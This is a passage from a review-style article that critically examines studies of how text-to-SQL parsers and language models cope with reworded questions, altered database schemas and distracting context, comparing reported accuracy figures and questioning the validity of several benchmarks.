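| Generator with similarity reward | 7.76 | 90.3 | 7.0 |
| SAGE | 17.61 | 78.7 | 13.9 |

The unconstrained attack has the highest flip rate, but most of its questions are invalid. Of every 1,000, about 495 change the parser's query, and about 797 have a different meaning from the original or none at all. A different query might be correct for an invalid question, so at most about 203 of the flips are genuine errors, and possibly none are.

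The same uncertainty applies to SAGE. Of 1,000 questions, about 176 flip the query and 213 are invalid, so there could be anywhere from 0 to 176 genuine errors. The products are only a rough guide, and probably too high, because a question whose meaning has changed is more likely to flip the query. Zhu and colleagues conclude that SAGE produces more real adversarial questions than any other method they tried. Even the products do not support this, since kNN's is slightly higher, although its questions are less fluent.

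Adding the parser's error to the generator raised the flip rate by 9.85 points but lowered validity by 11.6, so the extra flips could have come largely from questions whose meaning had changed. To find out, the annotators would have had to judge a sample of the flipped questions separately. The examples above show that SQLova made genuine errors on some reworded questions, but they don't show how often.

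### What retraining on SAGE's questions changed

Zhu and colleagues also used SAGE to create 56,000 training questions and retrained SQLova with the smaller BERT on these and the original data. They concluded that the new examples improved "question understanding and knowledge reasoning", as well as robustness to various attacks.

| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy on WikiSQL | 84.5 | 85.5 |
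| Queries flipped by SAGE | 16.55 | 10.30 |
| Queries flipped by kNN | 27.36 | 25.29 |
| Queries flipped by unconstrained changes | 53.97 | 53.46 |

In relative terms, the flip rate fell by 38% for SAGE, 8% for kNN and 1% for the unconstrained attack. The new training questions therefore helped mainly against SAGE, which had generated them, much as training made BiDAF resistant to ADDSENT but not ADDSENTMOD. The unconstrained attack is a poor test of understanding because about 80% of its questions are invalid, and a parser that understood them would often have to change its query. The kNN attack is more informative because most of its questions are valid, and its flip rate fell by only two percentage points.

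The one-point gain in accuracy might also have come from training on more phrasings of each query. Zhu and colleagues could have tested this by comparing SAGE's questions with the same number from the generator that was not designed to mislead SQLova, but they don't report doing so. If about 21% of SAGE's training questions were invalid, as in the test sample, roughly 12,000 of them had the wrong query as their label. Training on these might make a parser less sensitive to real differences in meaning, which neither a flip rate nor the ordinary test would reveal.

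There is even less evidence of better "knowledge reasoning", because SQLova does not take the table's cells as input and the database engine does the arithmetic. The results are consistent with a parser that can map somewhat more wordings to queries it could already produce.

### Three neural parsers and six kinds of change

Huang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers*, put more effort into checking that adversarial examples are valid. They define an adversarial example as a question that people judge to mean exactly the same as the original but that the parser turns into an incorrect logical form. They tested three parsers: a standard sequence-to-sequence network, Coarse2Fine, and TranX, which uses grammar rules to avoid invalid output. The questions came from GeoQuery, ATIS and Jobs (a small dataset of questions about job listings).

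Huang and colleagues made six kinds of change to the questions. The first three inserted, deleted or replaced a function word such as "the" or "in". The fourth replaced a content word with one that a language model suggested. The fifth translated the question into Russian, French or Japanese and back into English, and the sixth rearranged the words. They assumed that changes to function words rarely alter the meaning, so crowdworkers checked only the last three kinds. A question stayed in the test if at least two of three workers agreed that its meaning was the same. This kept 83% of the content-word replacements and 82% of the translations, but only 61% of the reordered questions.

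The table gives Coarse2Fine's accuracy before and after five of these changes. The scores before the change differ slightly because each test uses a different subset of questions.

| Change | GeoQuery, before | GeoQuery, after | ATIS, before | ATIS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a function word | 87.6 | 85.2 | 84.2 | 82.7 |
| Replace a function word | 87.0 | 82.3 | 86.1 | 68.2 |
| Replace a content word | 87.4 | 70.9 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
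| Translate and translate back | 86.9 | 56.3 | 86.6 | 63.3 |
| Rearrange the words | 90.8 | 48.9 | 87.0 | 52.1 |

When "main" replaced "major" in a question about the major rivers of Ohio, all three parsers left out the condition that the rivers be major, so their queries would have returned every river in the state. This is good evidence that the parsers depended on the word "major", because few readers would think the question had changed.

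Rearranging the words had the largest effect on both datasets. It would not affect a system that only matched individual words, so these parsers must also have relied on word orders they had seen in training. One rearranged question was "the largest population is in what state", which a person can understand but would seldom ask.

Some of the accepted rewordings are also doubtful. Back translation turned "list job using sql" into "what kind of work do you have with sql", which could be a request for types of work rather than a list of jobs. Majority agreement among three crowdworkers does not rule out such cases.

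Huang and colleagues then added automatically reworded questions to the training data. This improved Coarse2Fine on all three of their robustness measures and left its accuracy on the original questions about the same. Because the test used the same kinds of change, the gain is not evidence that the model handles other kinds better. Training on small shifts of the word vectors, which Yang and colleagues had tried on SQuAD, made little difference except on the Jobs dataset.

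### Codex with and without examples

The parsers in that study had learned from a few hundred or a few thousand questions. In *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*, Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a large language model, exposed to much more English, would be less sensitive to wording. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, the table definitions and some sample rows, and asked it to write SQL. The test questions came from the query-based splits of GeoQuery and Scholar. For each kind of change, a program generated 20 versions and kept the ten most similar to the original, from which people chose the best.

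The table shows Codex's execution accuracy on GeoQuery, first without and then with 50 solved examples in the prompt.

| Question | No examples (%) | 50 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 84.6 |
| Two words misspelled | 53.9 | 82.4 |
| Two words swapped | 37.4 | 63.1 |
| Phrases such as "who is who" added | 35.7 | 59.9 |
| Completely rewritten | 31.9 | 57.3 |

One rewrite changed "what can you tell me about the population of missouri" to "What information can you provide on Missouri's population?", and Codex no longer answered correctly. Misspellings hardly affected accuracy, so training on a wide range of text did help with one kind of variation.

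Adding 50 examples raised Codex's accuracy by about 25 points on the rewritten questions and 27 on the originals, so the gap did not close. But as a proportion of its accuracy on the originals, Codex's accuracy on the rewritten questions rose from 56% to 68%. Zhuo and colleagues also calculated robust accuracy, the share of questions it originally answered correctly that it still answers correctly after a change. Averaged over all seven kinds of change, robust accuracy rose from 75.7% with five examples to 83.2% with 50.

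Adding reworded questions to the prompt did little to improve robust accuracy. On GeoQuery, the average was 77.3% with ten ordinary examples. Adding reworded versions brought it to between 77.3% and 78.5%, depending on the kind of rewording, while adding ten more ordinary examples brought it to 78.7%. None of these differences means much, because a separate run with 50 randomly chosen examples gave 73.2% instead of 83.2%. The choice of examples can evidently matter more than whether they are adversarial. Zhuo and colleagues got their best result, 85.1%, with examples chosen for variety.

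### Paraphrases that a language model writes from the query

Newer studies use language models to write the rewordings as well. Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, started from the reference query, as SAGE does. They gave a language model the query and the schema and had it write ten questions for each of 1,000 examples from Spider. Their results, in execution accuracy, are:

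| Model | Original questions (%) | Paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 77.1 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.4 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 62.9 | 42.5 |

Safarzadeh and colleagues expected a question written from the schema to be easier to connect to the right tables and columns, so they attribute the lower scores to sensitivity to wording. But the paraphrases may also have lost information. One original question asked for the number of countries in each continent, listed with the continent's id and name. The paraphrase was "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" The researchers treat these as equivalent, although the paraphrase omits the id. A model could reasonably answer it with only names and numbers, but the result wouldn't match the reference.

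Their validity check might not catch this. It compares the vectors of the two questions, and two questions about countries and continents have similar vectors even if they ask for different columns. The researchers set the similarity threshold at 0.6 after experts annotated examples, and more than 98% of the paraphrases passed.

They also propose a correction for imperfect paraphrases. If *A* is the accuracy on the paraphrases and *CS* is the confidence, from 0 to 1, that the meaning is the same, the true accuracy is

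$$A_{\text{true}} = A \pm (1 - CS)\, A$$

They suggest that vector similarity can replace human confidence scores. The average similarity on Spider was 0.81, which gives a margin of 12.7 points for the larger Llama model and 12.4 for GPT-4o mini. These two models' accuracy fell by 10.2 and 12.2 points, so by the paper's formula, imperfect paraphrases could account for both drops. The smaller Llama model lost 20.4 points, well beyond its margin of 8.1, which makes it the clearest case of sensitivity to wording.

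*SQLStructEval* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. A language model suggests paraphrases, and people reject any that introduce ambiguity or change the selected columns, the aggregation, a condition or the order of the results. The continent paraphrase would fail this check, and SAGE's question about wins might too.

### An automated search for rewordings that fail

Wang, Chi and colleagues report much larger effects in *Beyond Static Rules* (2026). Their system, SAGE, is unrelated to the 2020 system of the same name. It takes only questions that the target model has answered correctly and searches for a version that the model gets wrong.

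1. A language model, Qwen3-32B, suggests three ways in which the target might misunderstand the question.
2. It rewrites the question and its background note, or the descriptions of columns, to exploit one of these weaknesses. It can consult a list of earlier failures, which initially contains patterns from studies such as *Dr.Spider* (2023), a benchmark that includes several categories of paraphrase.
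3. The same model, in a separate role as checker, decides whether the correct answer is still the same.
4. If the target now returns a wrong result, the system summarises the failure and adds it to the list. Otherwise, it can try again in the next round, up to a total of three rounds.

Averaged over three open models, the search broke 77.0% of the correct answers on BIRD and 58.5% on Spider. On BIRD, the full search broke 84.5% of the answers of Gemma-3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, and it still broke 73.8% when it could change only the question and its note.

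These percentages give the share of questions for which at least one attempt succeeded, so they cannot be compared with Safarzadeh and colleagues' figures, which are averages over all paraphrases. A model that failed on a random 20% of rewordings would fail at least once in six attempts on about 74% of questions. In the search against Gemma-3, the rate rose from 54.1% after one round to 72.5% after two and 84.5% after three. Wang and colleagues credit the growing list of failures for the improvement, and compare it with a fixed list of patterns, which succeeded on 54.1% of questions. The full system had the same rate after a single round, so much of the improvement may have come from extra attempts.

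Repeated attempts can also produce random failures. The models ran with their default sampling settings, which normally include some randomness, so a model might occasionally write a wrong query even for the original question. Wang and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

Their evidence that the altered examples are valid is better than in most earlier work but leaves room for doubt. Three annotators judged 100 altered examples, and the checker agreed with the majority in 89.3% of cases. A second language model, GPT-5.1, agreed with 96.5% of the checker's approvals when only the question had changed. However, a search that continues until something fails will tend to find the checker's mistakes, so invalid examples may be more common among the failures than among all approved rewordings. The rewriting instructions also call for more "contextual framing, ambiguity, or reasoning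 cues" while requiring the answer to stay the same, so a model could fail by choosing another reasonable reading of an ambiguous question, which would not show that it had misunderstood the question.

Faulty labels in BIRD can also make the search count a correct query as a failure. Recent audits found faults in roughly a quarter to a half of the examples in BIRD's development set. The search starts from answers that match the reference, so if the reference is wrong, the model's original answer is wrong too. If a clearer wording then led the model to the right query, the search would record a failure.

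The open models scored between 53.7% and 70.5% on BIRD's development set before the search. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) lists 81.67% as the strongest published result on its test set, so the findings may not hold for the best systems. Wang and colleagues ran one round against GPT-4o, using the list of failures from Gemma-3, and GPT-4o got wrong 65.8% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Either many of the weaknesses were not specific to one model, or the rewritten questions were ambiguous enough to mislead several.

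They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on 1,580 examples that the search had produced from BIRD's training set. Its accuracy rose from 4.4% to 9.6% under attack and from 42.6% to 52.9% on BIRD's ordinary development questions. Wang and colleagues did not compare this with fine-tuning on the same number of unaltered BIRD questions, which might have produced much of the improvement.

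## Changing the table or the database schema

A tester can also keep the question the same and change the table without changing its facts, by renaming or moving a column or replacing it with other columns that hold the same information. A person who reads the new headers should still succeed, but a parser that links the question to columns by their spelling should fail.

The football draft table from *Seq2SQL* can illustrate this. The question "How many CFL teams are from York College?" needs the condition `College = "York"`, and the word "college" is in both the question and the column name. Suppose the tester renames the column "School". The correct query becomes

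`SELECT COUNT CFL Team FROM CFLDraft WHERE School = "York"`

and still returns 2. But no column name now matches "college", while "CFL Team" still resembles two words of the question. A parser that relies on shared words might therefore write `CFL Team = "York"`, which returns 0. Renaming a column changes the correct query but not the answer. Shuffling the rows should change neither.

### Right answers from the wrong cells

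In *Adversarial TableQA*, Cho, Amplayo and colleagues (2018) changed the values in a table instead of its headers. They collected 21 question templates from baseball experts and paraphrased them into about 36,000 questions on tables of players' statistics. They also labelled the cells that each answer depends on. Neural Programmer, whose accuracy Mudrakarta and colleagues had lowered with meaningless phrases, answered 32.4% of the test questions correctly but chose exactly the right cells for only 22.9%, so at least 29% of its correct answers came from the wrong cells.

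Many of the correct answers were 0, which made lucky guesses easier. Cho and his co-authors made 0 less frequent by changing values that had no effect on the correct answers. Neural Programmer's accuracy fell to 31.2%, and that of SEMPRE, an older semantic parser, fell from 64.4% to 62.6%. The researchers altered only 12% of the test set, so if the scores cover the whole set, accuracy on the altered part fell by about 10 points for Neural Programmer and 15 for SEMPRE.

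Cho and colleagues' own system, Neural Operator, barely changed, from 80.3% to 80.1%. They had trained it on labels for the right cells as well as on the answers. The gap between its correct answers and its correct choices of cells was 8 points, slightly more than SEMPRE's, though Cho and colleagues describe it as minimal. Even this system therefore got some answers right for the wrong reasons.

### Seven changes to Wikipedia tables

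For *RobuT*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had 15 graduate students alter examples from WikiSQL, WikiTableQuestions and a set of conversational questions about tables. Of the benchmark's ten kinds of change, seven affect only the table, two reword the question, and one combines several changes. The table below covers the seven table-only changes, tested on WikiTableQuestions. The figures are robust accuracy, the percentage of originally correct answers that stayed correct after the change.

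| Change to the table | TAPAS | TableFormer | TAPEX | OmniTab | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for column names | 81.1 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Abbreviated column names | 76.1 | 76.9 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 93.8 |
| Rows shuffled | 74.8 | 97.0 | 71.7 | 77.8 | 90.2 |
| Columns shuffled | 86.5 | 99.1 | 81.4 | 89.2 | 93.3 |
| Column replaced by equivalent ones | 73.4 | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.7 | 81.4 |
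| Column removed if others imply it | 91.0 | 87.2 | 94.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |
| Related columns added | 89.3 | 83.5 | 80.1 | 84.8 | 85.6 |

The first four systems are networks trained on large collections of tables and then on the benchmark. They read the whole table and answer without writing SQL.

Shuffling the rows is the cleanest test, because the researchers excluded questions about position, such as which region is listed last. TAPEX still fell from 56.9% to 45.7%. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that answers in WikiTableQuestions often come from the first three or last two rows, so a system could learn to prefer those rows. TableFormer, which was designed to ignore the order of rows and columns, lost only 0.1 points, but it did no better than TAPEX when the column names changed.

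GPT-3 kept the largest share of its correct answers under four of the seven changes, but it had answered only 42.9% of the original questions correctly, compared with OmniTab's 61.0%. OmniTab still had much higher accuracy after the column names changed. GPT-3 was tested on 200 examples per change and had originally answered only about 85 of them correctly, so its lead over OmniTab on synonyms amounts to two or three questions. The researchers also ran GPT-3 with settings that make its output partly random, so some answers could have changed even if the table had not.

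They then used GPT-3 and Codex to write altered training examples. TAPEX's accuracy on tables with synonyms rose from 48.4% to 52.5%, but its accuracy on the original questions fell from 57.3% to 55.3%. As with ADDSENT, the training examples contained the same kinds of change as the test.

### Spider and the sets built on it

A system that answers from a single table does not have to work out which table to use. Spider, which Yu and colleagues released in 2018, has databases with several tables and tests parsers on databases that were not in their training data. A parser therefore cannot rely on memorising how people refer to each column. It can still match words in the question to column names, because the people who wrote the questions knew SQL and could see the database, and they often repeated those names.

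Several groups built altered versions of Spider to remove this help:

- Spider-Syn (2021) replaces words in the question that match the schema. "Teachers whose hometown" becomes "teachers whose birthplace", for example, while the column keeps its name.
- Spider-DK (2021) has questions that require domain knowledge to connect them to the database.
- ADVETA (2022) changes the tables themselves, by replacing column names and adding related columns.

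Replacing the word in the question or in the schema breaks the same link. However, a developer can choose the names in a database but not the words its users will type.

### The 17 test sets of Dr.Spider

*Dr.Spider* brings these kinds of change together in 17 test sets with about 15,000 altered examples, all made from Spider's development set. Each example is paired with its original, so scores on the two versions are directly comparable.

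Three of the sets change the database. In one, a program replaces column names with synonyms, such as "nation" for "country". In another, it abbreviates them, so that "ranking_points" becomes "rank_pts". In the third, it replaces a column with others that hold equivalent information. For instance, "birthyear" replaces "age", "firstname" and "lastname" replace "fullname", or three true-or-false columns replace a list of degrees. The program also updates the reference query. The researchers used only questions whose query mentions an altered column, because an earlier study found that changes elsewhere in the database lowered scores by only 2.5 points on average.

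Nine sets each reword the question in a particular way, such as leaving out a column name that the reader can infer. A language model wrote these rewordings, and annotators who knew SQL reviewed them and accepted 63%. On the examples that all three annotators reviewed, their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The other five sets slightly change the question's meaning, for example from "3 youngest winners" to "8 youngest winners", and update the reference query to match. Like the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, they test for overstability.

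The table shows execution accuracy before and after the changes. RATSQL and SmBoP are parsers built on BERT and a related network. Picard was the best parser on Spider at the time. It uses T5, a network with 3 billion parameters, and rejects invalid SQL as it generates a query. All three were trained on Spider, whereas Codex received only a prompt.

| Change | RATSQL | SmBoP | Picard | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
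| Synonyms for column names | 65.7 → 45.4 | 70.8 → 53.9 | 73.0 → 56.5 | 68.9 → 62.0 |
| Abbreviated column names | 67.0 → 44.2 | 72.2 → 59.0 | 74.9 → 64.7 | 70.2 → 68.6 |
| Equivalent columns | 79.8 → 12.0 | 81.2 → 37.2 | 88.7 → 43.7 | 78.8 → 51.6 |
| Question reworded (average of 9 sets) | 70.2 → 50.7 | 76.6 → 58.1 | 76.0 → 65.0 | 75.3 → 60.8 |
| Question and query changed (average of 5 sets) | 68.8 → 62.4 | 74.7 → 72.2 | 76.3 → 74.0 | 74.6 → 73.1 |
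| All 17 sets | 69.9 → 51.2 | 75.7 → 60.8 | 76.6 → 65.9 | 74.6 → 64.4 |

The researchers report that Picard, the most robust of the parsers trained on Spider, lost 14.0% of its accuracy overall (10.7 points) and 50.7% on its worst test set (45.0 points). The overall figure depends on the mix of test sets, since nine of the 17 sets reword the question and only three change the database. On those three, Picard lost 23.9 points on average.

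The equivalent columns require more than recognising a new name. One question asks for the names and release years of the youngest singer's songs. The original query sorts by "age" and takes the first row. When "birthyear" replaces "age", the youngest singer has the highest value, so the parser also has to reverse the order. Picard still sorted by "age". It sometimes managed the extra step, as it handled the same substitution correctly for "Find the type and weight of the youngest pet". Failures on this set therefore reflect both weak name matching and the difficulty of a harder query.

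The small changes of meaning caused less trouble. Picard lost only 2.3 points on average, which suggests that it did not simply repeat a familiar query for a familiar question. But it misread "8 youngest winners" as a request for winners whose age was 8.

### Which designs held up

Larger networks were more robust. The smallest of three versions of T5 kept 66.9% of its correct answers across all the sets, the middle one 76.4% and the largest 78.5%.

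*Dr.Spider* also compares two parsers that read the input the same way but write the query differently. SmBoP starts with small pieces and combines them, while GraPPa starts with the overall structure and fills it in. On the altered databases, SmBoP averaged 45.8 and GraPPa 36.0, measured by whether their queries matched the reference. The researchers conclude that building from small pieces makes a parser more robust to changes in the database. However, both parsers scored 49.4 with synonyms, and they were within a point of each other with abbreviations. Almost the whole difference came from the equivalent columns, a set of only 382 examples on which SmBoP scored 34.0 and GraPPa 5.2, so the conclusion may not extend to other changes.

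Another feature searches the database for cells that match words in the question and adds those cells to the parser's input. When a question left out a column name but gave a value from that column, T5 kept 78.1% of its correct answers with this feature and 68.7% without it. The feature helps because the match shows which column contains the value. But it also relies on matching spelling, and it made T5 slightly less robust when the question implied a column without giving a value from it.

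### Would a person understand the new name?

Some of these failures may be the tester's fault. A person would probably read "rank_pts" as ranking points, but other abbreviations could be obscure to anyone, and a listed synonym may not fit the table.

Zhao and colleagues checked for this most directly. Their annotators accepted an abbreviation only if it suited the table. Two evaluators rated 100 altered examples of each kind from 1 to 5. The average rating was at least 4 for 95.5% of the synonyms and 90.5% of the abbreviations. This is good evidence that most of the new names were reasonable, but the evaluators did not answer the questions, so the systems' accuracy can't be compared with human accuracy.

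*Dr.Spider* took its synonyms from ADVETA's dictionary and its abbreviations from a public website. It reports a human review of the reworded questions but not of the new column names. Still, Codex's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points when the names were abbreviated, so most of them must still have contained enough information to find the right column. Picard's loss of 10.2 points on the same set is therefore hard to blame on obscure names. *Dr.Spider* suggests that Codex had seen many abbreviated column names in the code it was trained on. Codex's prompt also included sample rows from each table, which would help a person too.

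The same argument is weaker for synonyms, where Codex lost 6.9 points, and fails for equivalent columns, where it lost 27.2. People would probably handle the change from "age" to "birthyear", but no one measured how often they would make mistakes.

### Searching for weaknesses without altering anything

All these tests depend on someone thinking of the right change. In *SQLSpace*, Srikanth, Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) instead looked for weaknesses in existing examples. They used language models to describe 10,697 text-to-SQL examples and suggest features that many examples shared. Removing duplicates left 187 yes-or-no features, such as whether a question uses exact column names or its query contains another query. GPT-4o then judged which features each example in the development sets of Spider and BIRD had, and a program sorted the examples into 14 groups with similar features.

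Thirteen language models, all from 2024 or earlier, did badly on the same two groups of questions. GPT-4o answered 88.5% of the questions correctly in its best group, but only 27.4% and 33.1% in these two. The questions in the lowest-scoring group contained complex conditions and technical jargon, but 223 of the 230 came from BIRD, on which GPT-4o scored only 43.7% overall. The group's low score thus partly reflects the harder benchmark, and BIRD's faulty labels could lower it further.

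The features are not fully reliable either, since GPT-4o's judgements were right 73% of the time in a sample that two of the researchers checked by hand. More importantly, the groups differ in many ways at once, so a low score is not enough to identify which feature caused the failures. Srikanth and colleagues tried to test this by having GPT-4o rewrite BIRD questions without a feature that predicted failure. The accuracy of Code Gemma, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose only from 31.2% to 31.9%. It reached 37.7% when the model got credit if any of three rewrites worked, but three attempts would raise the score somewhat anyway. The method can suggest where to look for a weakness, but renaming a column tests one possible cause in a more controlled way.

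### The same facts in ten database designs

*Same Data, Different Schemas* (Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande, 2026) tested newer language models on much larger schema changes. The researchers began with an entity-relationship model, which describes the things in a domain and the links between them without specifying any tables. One of their two domains was social media, where some accounts belong to creators and some creators are streamers. A database designer could put all accounts in one table with a column for their type, or give each type its own table. The researchers made ten such designs and filled them with the same facts.

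They then gave each model 15 questions on every design. They had no reference answers, so they measured how often a model's queries returned the same result under two designs. Ten designs make 45 pairs. If nine designs give the same result and the tenth gives a different one, 36 pairs agree, or 80%. If six designs give one result and four give another, 21 pairs agree, or about 47%.

| Model family | Social media: pairs in agreement (%) | Retail: pairs in agreement (%) |
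|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6 | 88.7 |
| Claude | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| ChatGPT | 43.6 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek | 33.9 | 47.4 |

Kanchinadam and colleagues attribute the higher agreement on the retail data partly to clearer questions and partly to newer versions of the models.

Some of the disagreements were clear errors. One question was how many times people have viewed each creator's content. Under a design that stores all accounts in one table and streamers in a separate one, a model's query covered only the streamers and returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843. Another was which streamers have hosted the most live streams. Under one design, Gemini's query included live content with no host, so it put a blank streamer with 2,000 streams at the top of the list.

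Other disagreements may come from ambiguity in the question. For "How many clips were derived from each live stream?", one of Claude's queries listed only streams with at least one clip, and another also included streams with none. It is unclear from the question which is right. A model that interpreted the question differently each time would get a low score even if both queries were reasonable.

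The study also did not ask a model the same question twice about the same design, so it cannot separate the effect of the schema from ordinary variation between runs. Such variation could explain why DeepSeek gave two different queries, one of them wrong, for a question whose relevant tables had the same structure in both designs. But agreement can make the models look better than they are, because two queries may return the same wrong result. The results are good evidence that these models often answer the same question inconsistently, but they do not show how much of the inconsistency comes from the schema.

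When the researchers added the entity-relationship model and a description of each design to the retail prompts, disagreement fell to about 10% overall. Many of the earlier errors may have come from missing information about what the tables represented, which a person would also have needed. But some errors remained. When asked which clothing items had the most matching accessories, the models wrote queries that paired "Leather Swimwear" with five accessories under one design and four under another, although both databases contained the same facts.

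## Irrelevant text in the prompts of current language models

A model needs a table's column names to answer a question about the table, but it does not need much of the other text in a typical prompt, which may include search results on a related subject or earlier conversation about something else. The 2017 test can be applied to such prompts by adding irrelevant text and checking whether the model still answers correctly.

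The results are harder to interpret than those for ADDSENT, because a language model may have memorized the answer and its output is usually partly random. The added text may also be thousands of words long, and its length alone might cause errors.

### An extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) inserted one irrelevant sentence into school arithmetic problems, and the models solved fewer of them. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) included a similar test, which added a clause that seems relevant but does not change the answer.

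Suppose a problem reads: "Ana picks 12 apples on Monday and 8 on Tuesday. Five of Tuesday's apples are small. How many apples did she pick?" The answer is 20. A model that answers 15 has subtracted a number just because it was there. Researchers disagree about whether such a clause would mislead people too. Pupils learn to expect that every number in a school problem has a use, so some might also subtract the five. Giving people the same altered problems would help settle this, as it did for ADDSENT.

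### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Many question-answering systems search a collection of documents and put the best matches in the prompt. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how easily an irrelevant search result misleads a model. They gave the model a question *q* and one irrelevant passage *p*, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

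$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.3, the passage scores 0.7.

The passages came from ordinary searches, from searches designed to avoid the answer, and from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude wrote four kinds: a passage on a related topic, one about a hypothetical case with a different answer, one that denies a wrong answer, and one that presents a wrong answer as uncertain. Ordinary search results were among the most distracting. Higher-ranked irrelevant results distracted more than lower-ranked ones, and the top ones became more distracting when a second program re-ranked the results. This makes sense because an irrelevant passage ranks highly only if it resembles the question.

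The researchers then put a distracting passage in the prompt next to one that contained the answer. They used Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and counted a response as correct if it included the reference answer. Weak distractors had a distracting effect below 0.2, and hard distractors had one above 0.8. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the two passage orders.

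| Model | Answer passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| Falcon 3, 3 billion | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 |
| Falcon 3, 7 billion | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 |

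One question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The answer passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor mentions a popular belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and says twice that this is wrong. The smaller Falcon model still answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". A careful reader would not make this mistake, so it is good evidence that the model picked out a film title and missed the denial.

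This is the recent study closest in design to the 2017 test, because both add text that resembles the question to a passage that contains the answer. The hard distractors lowered the scores of these seven models by 9.4 points on average, while one random ADDSENT sentence lowered the F1 of the sixteen systems of 2017 by 28.8 points. The newer models are probably more robust, but the two figures are not directly comparable. A response that named both films would count as correct in this study but would get a lower F1 score. The models may also have known many of the answers already.

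The distractors in Amiraz and colleagues' study are less carefully controlled than ADDSENT's. They used a program to remove passages that contained or implied the reference answer, but the program did not remove passages that gave a different answer. Some of the hard distractors may therefore contradict the answer passage, and a reader would have to decide which to believe. The study has no human scores to show how often this happens.

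Amiraz and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on prompts with highly distracting passages. On Natural Questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama then scored 49.4%, compared with 46.9% after training on ordinary search results. It did better only when no passage contained the answer, scoring 32.0% rather than 21.0%. When a passage did contain the answer, it scored 59.8% rather than 62.4%. The training evidently made the model better at answering from memory when the passages were useless, but not at finding the answer among them.

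### Random text and hard distractors

*Lost in the Noise* covers a wider range of tasks. It adds random documents, random chat history or hard distractors to eleven tests of question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use. For the reasoning and alignment tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote hard distractors that looked relevant, and a language model checked that they neither changed nor revealed the answer. The question-answering tests already came with hard distractors.

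All seven models in the study reason step by step before they answer. The table shows their scores on *MuSiQue*, whose questions require several connected facts.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
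| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 75.0 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 70.0 | 68.0 | 60.4 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama, 8 billion | 60.0 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 8.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score without distractors. Random text barely lowered that score, but the hard distractors lowered it by 50 points. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 13 points with the hard distractors. *MuSiQue* already includes these distractors, so the drop reflects both how much easier the questions become without them and how well the models ignore irrelevant text.

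The most striking figure in the study is a fall of 80.6% for the distilled Llama model. It comes from the harmonic mean of the *n* test scores:

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/x_i}$$

The harmonic mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. If a model scores 80 and 10 on two tests and the 10 falls to 1, the ordinary mean drops by 10%, from 45 to 40.5, but the harmonic mean drops by 89%, from 17.8 to 2.0. The Llama model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which accounts for much of the 80.6% drop. The model's ordinary mean fell by about 45%.

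The study also tested models on BBQ, which measures whether a model falls back on social stereotypes. According to its results table, hard distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0. The study's text, however, cites the larger drops as evidence that random text was enough to make models misbehave.

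The researchers tried four remedies: a special prompt, programs that reorganise the context, fine-tuning on worked examples, and reinforcement learning. They also added a second reward to the reinforcement learning, given when the model copied or paraphrased the useful evidence before answering. Reorganising the context made no clear difference. The table gives the harmonic means for the other remedies under hard distractors.

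| Remedy | Qwen3, 4 billion | Distilled Llama, 8 billion | Qwen3, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Special prompt | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for answer and evidence | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

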